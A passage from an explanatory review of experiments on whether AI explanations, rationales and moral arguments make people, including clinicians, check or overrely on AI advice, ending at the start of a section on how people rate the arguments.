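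But a rationale can also change *p*. Suppose the highlighted route looks so convincing that the participant now thinks the AI is wrong only one time in twenty. Her expected gain from checking falls to 0.05 × 0.9 × 50, or 2.25 cents. Checking now costs her 3 cents instead of 15, but that is still more than she expects to gain. Under the scrutiny hypothesis, a rationale works mainly by lowering *c* or raising *d*, while under the reassurance hypothesis it works mainly by lowering *p*.

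Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that written directions reassured people, who overrelied on the AI no more with the directions than without them. But the directions were just a list of left and right turns, and a moral argument might be more persuasive.

Parts of a moral argument, such as a claim about hospital policy, are easy to check. But if the chatbot concludes that the family's trust matters more than the fright the news may cause, she has to weigh the two herself to check that. This is most of the work of answering the original question, so the rationale saves her very little effort on this part.

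It may not seem that way to her, because an argument can be easy to read but hard to check. Anyone can see when a route goes through a wall, but a bad moral argument may contain only true sentences and still leave out the consideration that should have decided the matter, so the nurse could verify every sentence and still make an omission error.

In an earlier experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people written arguments for an AI's answers to law school admission test questions, a task closer to moral reasoning than solving mazes. The arguments didn't reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the arguments were too complicated to make checking easier, but say they don't know whether their account extends to tasks without a correct answer.

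The inequality also counts only the errors that checking would catch, not the moral understanding that Hills values. If the chatbot were always right, *p* would be zero and, by the inequality, the nurse would have no reason to check anything. If we add a term *u* for the value of moral understanding, the condition becomes *p* × *d* × *V* + *u* > *c*. A nurse who cares enough about understanding will then examine even a perfect adviser's reasons. The original inequality may explain why people accept advice without checking it, but it doesn't show that they should.

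### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

A person has to decide whether she is ready to give an answer before she decides whether to check it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this first decision, with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

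In the first four experiments, some participants could ask the AI for its answer. In the fifth, the answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table shows how often participants declined.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
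|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know" and gave fewer right answers. With no money at stake, they answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without the AI. Some must have abandoned right answers they would otherwise have given.

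The risk of losing money helped a little in experiment 3. Participants who faced it consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined more often, but still far less than people who had no AI. The researchers had predicted that access to the AI would weaken money's effect on people's willingness to decline, but they found no evidence that it did.

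These participants lost more money with the AI than without it. In experiment 3, people without it declined to answer 41% of the questions and got 27% right and 32% wrong, which works out at a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. People with it got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

Under these rules, answering pays only if a person is more than 50% sure. In experiment 2, people who had the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, though they got only 17% of the questions right. If they were that confident, it made sense for them to answer, and their mistake was believing that they knew the answer.

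Marcoccia and colleagues argue that users weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But someone who expected it to be good at film trivia had a reason to use its answers. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. The AI's answers were brief, so the results apply to advice that is close to a bare verdict, and none of the questions was about morality.

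"I don't know" can be a good answer to a moral question, at least for a while. A nurse who admits she is unsure may ask a senior colleague or find out what the patient wants. If a chatbot's quick verdict makes her feel sure, she has less reason to do either.

### Following answers that were easy to check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole. Their three main experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five, because a ten-cent ball would bring the total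 to $1.20.

Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give the right answer on certain puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short rationale. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

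Many participants probably didn't suspect an error. Effort alone doesn't easily explain these results, because checking an answer like "ten cents" takes only a few seconds of arithmetic. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers.

Across all the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave classify 73.2% of cases as surrender, meaning that the person gave the chatbot's wrong answer. This probably overstates how often the chatbot replaced people's own thinking, because people often reach the same wrong answer by themselves, and some may have read the rationale carefully and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares people who had the chatbot with people who didn't.

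In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They became much better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones:

| | Control group | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
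| Gap | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |

Shaw and Nave tested money and feedback together, so they can't separate their effects. Money gave participants a reason to check, and feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes. Every reply came with a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether the rationales made people more or less careful. Shaw and Nave leave the study of moral judgment to future research.

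Other researchers have compared how clinicians respond to advice with and without explanations, and some have tried cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. The feedback that helped in the puzzle experiment is hard to reproduce for moral questions, because how things turn out for the nurse seldom settles whether the chatbot was right. Her estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong may therefore depend mostly on how convincing its arguments sound.

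## Did showing clinicians the machine's reasons stop them following its mistakes?

Doctors can usually find out whether a patient had pneumonia, so medical researchers can count how often an AI's reasons help clinicians catch its mistakes. Nobody can check in the same way whether the nurse should tell the family. Clinicians need help, since even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions about mammograms. Regulators have hoped explanations would provide it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind its output.

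### Heat maps that showed the flaw

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from following an AI's mistakes. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

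Each clinician judged two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and six with an AI's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from models the researchers had trained to be biased. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see explanations as well.

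The explanations were heat maps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

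When the model was biased, clinicians with heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those without, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Heat maps may still have helped, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

The heat maps revealed the bias. When the model treated old age as a sign of pneumonia, the colour lay over the patient's bones, which lose density with age, rather than the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Here, the clinician would have to notice the colour on the bones, work out that the model was estimating age, and conclude that its prediction was weak evidence about the lungs.

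Even then, the clinician would know only that the prediction had a poor basis. She would still have to diagnose the patient herself, because an 85-year-old may have pneumonia anyway. In the maze experiment, people could rule out the suggested exit at a glance when the highlighted route crossed a wall. A heat map on the wrong bones doesn't rule out pneumonia, so it saves the clinician very little diagnostic work.

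### Do written reasons work better?

More clinicians might have objected if the biased model had written "this is probably pneumonia because the patient is over 80". *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but mostly weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both.

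Participants liked the written explanations best. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. But when the AI was wrong, participants who read its written reasons were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. They also agreed with the AI more often overall, in 67.3% of cases compared with an average of 63.8% for the other formats. Across all cases, participants were about equally accurate with each of the four formats.

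Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong finding. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation.

Explanations did help when right advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. In those cases, participants who saw both the text and the heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. A poor explanation can therefore work as a warning, but only if the AI's reasons tend to be visibly worse when its answers are wrong.

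Participants spent an average of 42.8 seconds on each X-ray when given written reasons, compared with 36.0 seconds without them. They evidently read the text, so skipping it can't fully explain the extra agreement. *AI Consilium (2026)* cites a similar result by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations increased doctors' agreement with its diagnoses even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

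### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Written reasons did better in a more recent experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

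Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with almost no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, but their figures for how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's support only half of this conclusion. The ranges in the table cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

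| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often than those who saw hardly any reasoning, but they followed its wrong diagnoses about as often. Palod and colleagues found the same pattern with reasoning traces for mathematics and science problems.

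Part of the gain also came from GPT-4 itself, which got one more of the 20 patients right when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. The reasoning still helped after they adjusted statistically for GPT-4's errors. Its benefit was no longer significant when they looked only at patients for whom all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded many of the cases where advice could make a difference. With only 23 or 24 radiologists in each group compared, the study doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

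The ranked list of five possibilities did worst. Radiologists who saw it followed its first suggestion in most of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so people stop searching for a sixth.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, measured the effect of an AI's suggested diagnoses separately from the effect of its reasoning. At a Chinese hospital, 28 doctors each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They did this first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions improved their diagnoses, mainly those of the less experienced doctors, but the reasoning added no significant further improvement.

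When the right disease was missing from the model's list of ten suggestions, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, whether or not they saw the model's reasoning. This is only weak evidence that the model misled them, because a doctor who starts with the wrong diagnosis has little chance of improving it without a correct suggestion. But it suggests that the reasoning seldom led doctors to an answer the model had missed.

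### What happened when doctors checked the evidence

Doctors might catch more mistakes if they had to examine the AI's evidence before deciding. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer to each, with passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook. Before giving a final answer, they had to rate whether each passage supported the AI's answer. They were told to do this whether or not they thought the AI's answer was right.

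Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's answer and its sources, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Both kinds of change depended heavily on what they made of the citations:

| Doctor's rating of the citations | Began wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | Began right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
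| None supports the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Doctors who checked and found no passage supporting the AI's wrong answer almost always kept their own. But in nearly half of the cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor judged that a passage supported the AI, and then usually changed to a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think these passages were often about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question.

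The results give some support to both the scrutiny and reassurance hypotheses. The doctors did examine the evidence, which protected them from some mistakes but made others more convincing. However, the researchers didn't control how good the citations looked. Doctors who already found the AI's answer plausible may have rated its sources more highly for that reason, rather than being persuaded by the sources. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 decisions, and no group saw the answers without citations.

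### Evidence that explanations help

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept its mistakes. But in some studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after reading its explanation for a wrong answer, which is the intended effect.

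Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, report a reduction in automation bias. They asked 23 clinicians whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. A model gave each patient a risk score. For half of the patients, it also showed which features had contributed to the score and how it had scored earlier patients, including its errors. In one case with this extra information and one without, the model wrongly recommended sending the patient home because it accounted only for COVID-19 and the patient had a complication of chemotherapy.

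Wysocki and colleagues found that explanations were also useful in ambiguous cases and helped less experienced staff learn. But for a substantial group of participants, explanations strengthened confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and made them rely on the model more. The study is too small to show which effect is larger. All participants saw the cases in the same order, with the explained ones last, and there were only two planted mistakes, one with explanations and one without. The explained mistake may have been easier to spot.

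Explanations may be more useful against the opposite problem, people ignoring good advice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen of a system that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it detected a cardiac arrest. The system recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who didn't. The alerts came with no explanation, so dispatchers couldn't tell whether a particular one was right. Hildt thinks this may be why they neglected the alerts, but notes that nobody has investigated the reasons. The system also raised many false alarms, which would give dispatchers who had sent ambulances to several of them good reason to ignore later alerts.

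### Can people guard against a bias they know about?

Another hope is that clinicians will resist bad advice if they know that AI makes mistakes and that people tend to follow them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

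About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Doctors whose ChatGPT recommendations contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is an average over all six patients, but the recommendations contained errors for only three. If the errors did not harm the doctors' work on the other three, the gap on the affected patients was about 28 points.

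This result is more striking because of how the trial planned to score doctors. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify? (2025)*, they would be asked for three possible diagnoses for each patient and the findings that supported and opposed each one. Writing down evidence on both sides evidently didn't cancel the effect of the errors, although doctors might have done worse without it. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. Chanda and colleagues note that the advice in such trials came without displayed evidence, so the trial also can't show what a rationale would have added.

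The EU's AI Act relies partly on this kind of awareness. Under Article 14, developers must design "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it when necessary. The article doesn't require a written rationale for every output, but overseers are expected to use any available interpretation tools. The drop in the trained doctors' scores suggests that a hospital could meet the awareness requirement while its staff still followed many wrong recommendations.

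Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after someone has used a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers the listed uses, such as sorting emergency calls, but not AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. It helps a patient challenge a decision already made, whereas the explanations in these experiments, such as heat maps, are supposed to help the clinician avoid making a bad one.

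The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. Article 14 was to start on the same date for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, including Article 14, to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. A general chatbot that answers the nurse's question about the family would normally fall outside both articles.

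### From diagnosis to ethics

Doctors often get the kind of feedback that helped people spot the chatbot's errors in the puzzle experiment, but the nurse probably never will. A lab test or the course of an illness may show a doctor that the AI was wrong, and she can trust it less next time. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, doctors rated the model's information only after learning the true diagnosis, and they rated it much lower when the model had missed the disease.

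The effects of explanations on agreement are easier to apply to moral questions, because researchers can measure agreement without knowing the right answer. If written reasons make clinicians somewhat more likely to agree with an AI, they may have the same effect on people facing moral questions, whether or not the AI is right. The effect could be larger, since a clinician can check the text against an X-ray, while the nurse can check much of a moral argument only against her own judgment. It could also be smaller, because people may hold firmer views about honesty than about shadows on a lung.

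The results on citations apply most directly to the factual parts of a moral rationale. Suppose the chatbot tells the nurse that harmless errors need not be disclosed, and cites a passage from the hospital's policy. The passage might exempt staff only from reporting harmless errors to the regulator. If she reads it the way some of the doctors read their citations, checking it will make her more confident in a false claim.

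Even when every fact is correct, the nurse still has to weigh the family's trust against their fright. Radiologists can face a similar gap between the facts and the conclusion. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes interviews with radiologists about an AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify each tumour the AI had marked, but not how it used those tumours to determine the stage.

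Some researchers have tried to make moral weighing visible. Hildt discusses a model that simulates moral decisions in medicine as a network, with some points representing medical facts and others representing ethical concepts. A clinician could see in such a network how the concepts are connected. But the clinician could not use later findings to check whether the network gave each concept the right weight, the way a radiologist can compare an AI's staging with what surgeons later find.

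## Does an argument make AI moral advice more influential than a bare verdict?

When judging X-rays, some clinicians were more willing to agree with an AI that gave written reasons. Three research groups have tested the effect of reasons on moral questions, giving some people only an AI's verdict and others a verdict with an argument. Two found no sign that the argument made the advice more influential. The third found a large effect, but its measure of influence is hard to interpret.

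### ChatGPT and the footbridge

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they showed these answers to people in the US who considered one of two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the "switch" dilemma, a person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In the "footbridge" dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

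Participants' judgments followed the advice in both dilemmas, and in the footbridge dilemma the advice determined which side the majority took. It had about the same influence whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them may have been right, since advice doesn't change everyone's mind. But the judgments participants said they would have made without advice also varied with the advice they had read, which suggests that some had adopted ChatGPT's position without noticing. Only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

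That experiment couldn't show whether people were following the argument or the verdict, because all the advice came with an argument. The same researchers separated the two in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), published in 2026 as *Justification optional*. In this experiment, 1,269 participants considered the footbridge dilemma and read advice for or against pushing the stranger, with or without an argument, from ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table shows how many approved of pushing when the advice came from ChatGPT.

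| ChatGPT's advice | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Verdict alone | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The gap measures the advice's influence, and it was 11 points smaller when ChatGPT gave an argument, though that difference could be due to chance. If the eight groups were about equal in size, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 25 points less influence with an argument to 3 points more. This argument is therefore unlikely to have made ChatGPT's advice much more influential, but the experiment doesn't show that arguments make no difference. The researchers also found no benefit from an argument when the advice came from a moral advisor.

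Participants noticed the arguments, because they rated advice with reasons as more plausible, but they didn't follow it more often than advice without reasons. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people use advice to escape from a dilemma. Either choice on the footbridge is terrible, and being told what to do ends the discomfort. People can find reasons for the choice afterwards.

Another explanation is that participants supplied the argument themselves. People don't need philosophical training to see that five deaths are worse than one, or that pushing someone off a bridge is killing him. A bare "push him" might lead a reader to think about the five people on the track and be persuaded by her own reasoning. That would be closer to deliberation than to escape. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by asking people to write down their thoughts as they decide, or by using a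 dilemma in which the best argument is hard to think of.

The experiment used only one dilemma, and ChatGPT wrote the text in December 2022. A newer model might write a more persuasive argument. The experiment also had no group without advice, so we can't tell how far each kind of advice moved people. Most people disapprove of pushing the stranger anyway, so advice to push may have changed many more minds than advice not to push.

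The researchers analysed only participants who passed comprehension questions. The 2023 experiment excluded 59% of the people it recruited because they failed similar questions about who had given the advice and what it was. Someone who can't remember the advice probably wasn't much influenced by it, so excluding them may make advice look more powerful than it is.

In 2023, Krügel and colleagues proposed teaching people about the limits of AI. By 2026 they thought people might also need ethical literacy, because advice attributed to a moral advisor had the same effect as advice attributed to an AI.

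### Selling a laptop to your uncle

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas closer to those people might take to a chatbot than the rare choice of whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then discover you could get $300 for it online.

In their first study, 189 people in the UK read advice that favoured either the selfish or the unselfish option in six such dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from a philosopher, Frederick Shields. On a 100-point scale from selfish to unselfish, people who read selfish advice answered about 13 to 15 points more selfishly than those who read unselfish advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the advice was no more persuasive when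 attributed to him.

The second study tested whether people discount advice from a chatbot that has already given them bad advice. The 490 participants first asked a chatbot about problems of their own choosing. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. When one person said their teammates weren't doing their share of a group project, it suggested holding daily interpretive dance sessions. The chatbot then advised participants on a dilemma such as the laptop sale, and they shifted towards its advice by about the same amount whether its earlier advice had been useful or useless.

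In the third study, 663 people each judged a dilemma, read advice to take the selfish option, and then judged the dilemma again. One group read four sentences of argument, including that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. A second group read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the argument's length, in case people are impressed by length alone. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

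The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The combined results for the first two groups imply that the argument moved people about 10 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The absurd reasons moved people 7 points the other way. The researchers hadn't predicted this result and advise treating it with caution.

As in the footbridge case, people recognised the better argument but were no more likely to follow it. They agreed more strongly that the chatbot had given good reasons, and said that its reasons had made them rethink. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. People don't seem to need a good argument if the chatbot sounds sensible, though they would ignore a chatbot that talked nonsense.

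This conclusion may be too strong, because the arguments the researchers called good may not have been very good. In the first study, participants rated the quality of selfish advice of this kind 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for unselfish advice. Participants may have been marking down the conclusion rather than the argument, but the third study used only selfish advice, and the case for keeping a promise to your uncle might have been more persuasive than the case for breaking it.

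The version without reasons also reminded people that they could get $300 online, which is the main reason for selling the laptop there. The study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a quarter of a standard deviation), but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

In four studies for a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff similarly found that people seemed to adopt an AI's moral advice to save themselves effort. AI and human advisers were about equally persuasive. But people were more likely to change their decisions when they found the advice helpful, so its content may still have mattered.

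### A talking AI that disagreed with everyone

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that AI moral advice was more influential when it included reasons. The team, from a neuroscience laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer, and many repeated it at least once.

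In the new experiment, 165 people judged 18 dilemmas, mostly variations on the trolley problem. In one, a firefighter can save five children only by pushing a man through a window to his death. Participants rated each action from 1, "completely unacceptable", to 5, "absolutely necessary". A control group answered alone. Another group answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answer. Two more groups heard answers from an "AI" that was really a recording in a robotic voice. For one of these groups, the recording also included a sentence or two of justification, such as that one option would save more lives. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors and the AI gave answers meant to go against what most people think.

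Venerina and colleagues report that people conformed to the AI much more when it gave a justification. The 42 people who heard reasons conformed 0.80 standard deviations more, on average, than the 41 who heard only answers, so a typical person who heard reasons conformed more than about 79% of those who didn't. The AI with reasons was about as influential as the six actors, with no significant difference.

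These results depend on how the researchers measured conformity, and the paper gives two definitions. Its methods section first defines a conformity rate, the share of the 12 dilemmas on which a participant agreed with the unusual answer. But the reported results use the average distance between a participant's ratings and a set of "predicted" ratings, which the paper says came from the control group. The paper treats a smaller distance as more conformity.

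Suppose the control group typically rated an action 2, and the AI rated it 5.

| Participant | Her rating | Distance from the control group | Distance from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Copies the AI | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A small distance means conformity only if the researchers measured it from the AI's answer. If they measured it from the control group's answer, the result is reversed, and the group that heard reasons stayed closer to what people think without advice. They probably meant distance from the AI's answers, which they had scripted to oppose the control group's.

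Interviews support that interpretation. Some people who had heard reasons described the AI as a guide, and one had thought an action categorically wrong until the AI explained why it might be right. People who had heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI as soulless or badly trained. But the researchers used the interviews as illustrations and didn't analyse them systematically.

The results for the video call are harder to interpret. Participants answered each question both aloud and on a private form. On the call with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed sharply from the written ones, presumably because people went along with the group only in public. Yet this group had the smallest distance, at 1.12, compared with 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without. If the index measures distance from the scripted answers, such a small distance makes sense for the spoken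 answers but not for the written ones. The paper doesn't specify which answers the index uses.

With the AI, people's spoken and written answers almost always matched. Venerina and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI's reasons really changed people's minds. But the answers matched most closely in the group that heard no reasons, and Venerina and colleagues say the AI hardly influenced that group. Matching answers could therefore also mean that people kept their own views.

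It is also unclear which kind of answer the AI was steering people toward. The methods section calls its scripted answers deontological, meaning based on duties such as not killing, but some interviewees remembered an AI that based its answers on the number of lives at stake. The paper doesn't report whether either AI group differed from the control group on the conformity index, so the bare answers may have had no influence.

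### Could both results be right?

| | Footbridge experiment | Everyday dilemmas, third study | Talking AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | About half of 1,269 | 443 | 83 |
| Dilemmas | 1 | 1 of 2 per person | 18 |
| How the advice arrived | Screenshot | On-screen chat | Robotic voice |
| What the AI recommended | Pushing or not pushing | The selfish option | Mostly unusual answers |
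| Effect of adding an argument | None detected | None detected | Large increase in reported conformity |

One explanation is that people need reasons only when an AI's answers seem odd. Someone who hears a machine give a series of strange moral verdicts may decide that it is broken, as some interviewees did. A brief appeal to a moral principle makes each verdict look considered. This would fit Landes and colleagues' suggestion that people follow advice unless something about it puts them off. In their study, advice to take more money for a laptop was selfish but not bizarre, so it didn't need defending.

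The footbridge results count against this explanation. Most people think it is wrong to push the stranger, yet 77% of participants approved of it after a bare recommendation to push. But those participants saw only one piece of advice, and people might accept one surprising answer from an AI more readily than twelve.

The setting may also have mattered. People who saw a screenshot could disagree with it silently, while participants in the Moscow experiment had to answer aloud straight after the AI had spoken. Contradicting a principle aloud may feel harder than contradicting a bare "yes". The AI that gave reasons also spoke for longer, and Venerina and colleagues didn't control for this.

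Alternatively, the Moscow result may be exaggerated or wrong. The comparison involved 83 people, and small experiments that find significant effects tend to overestimate them. The two studies that found no benefit from arguments were much larger, and their measures of influence are easier to interpret, so for now they are the better guide to the effect of ordinary chatbot advice. It is still unclear whether reasons make strange advice more acceptable.

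An experiment to settle the matter would use many dilemmas and include a group that gets no advice, which would show what people think when left alone. Everyone else would get either a common verdict or an unusual one. It would come with a good argument, a poor argument or filler of the same length, and people would answer in private. Some participants would see a single verdict and others a series of them. Each explanation predicts a different result:

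| Explanation | Common verdict | Unusual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Advice offers an escape | Arguments add nothing | Arguments add nothing |
| Reasons excuse odd answers | Arguments add nothing | Good and poor arguments both raise acceptance |
| Reasons make any verdict look already scrutinised | Good and poor arguments both raise acceptance | Good and poor arguments both raise acceptance |
| Reasons invite scrutiny | Good arguments raise acceptance; poor ones lower it | Good arguments raise acceptance; poor ones lower it |

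The experiment would need about 1,200 people in each of four groups, or nearly 5,000 for a single dilemma, to measure an argument's effect on the gap to within 5 percentage points. This assumes acceptance rates like those in the footbridge dilemma. Researchers could use fewer people if each judged several dilemmas.

### What people think of the arguments

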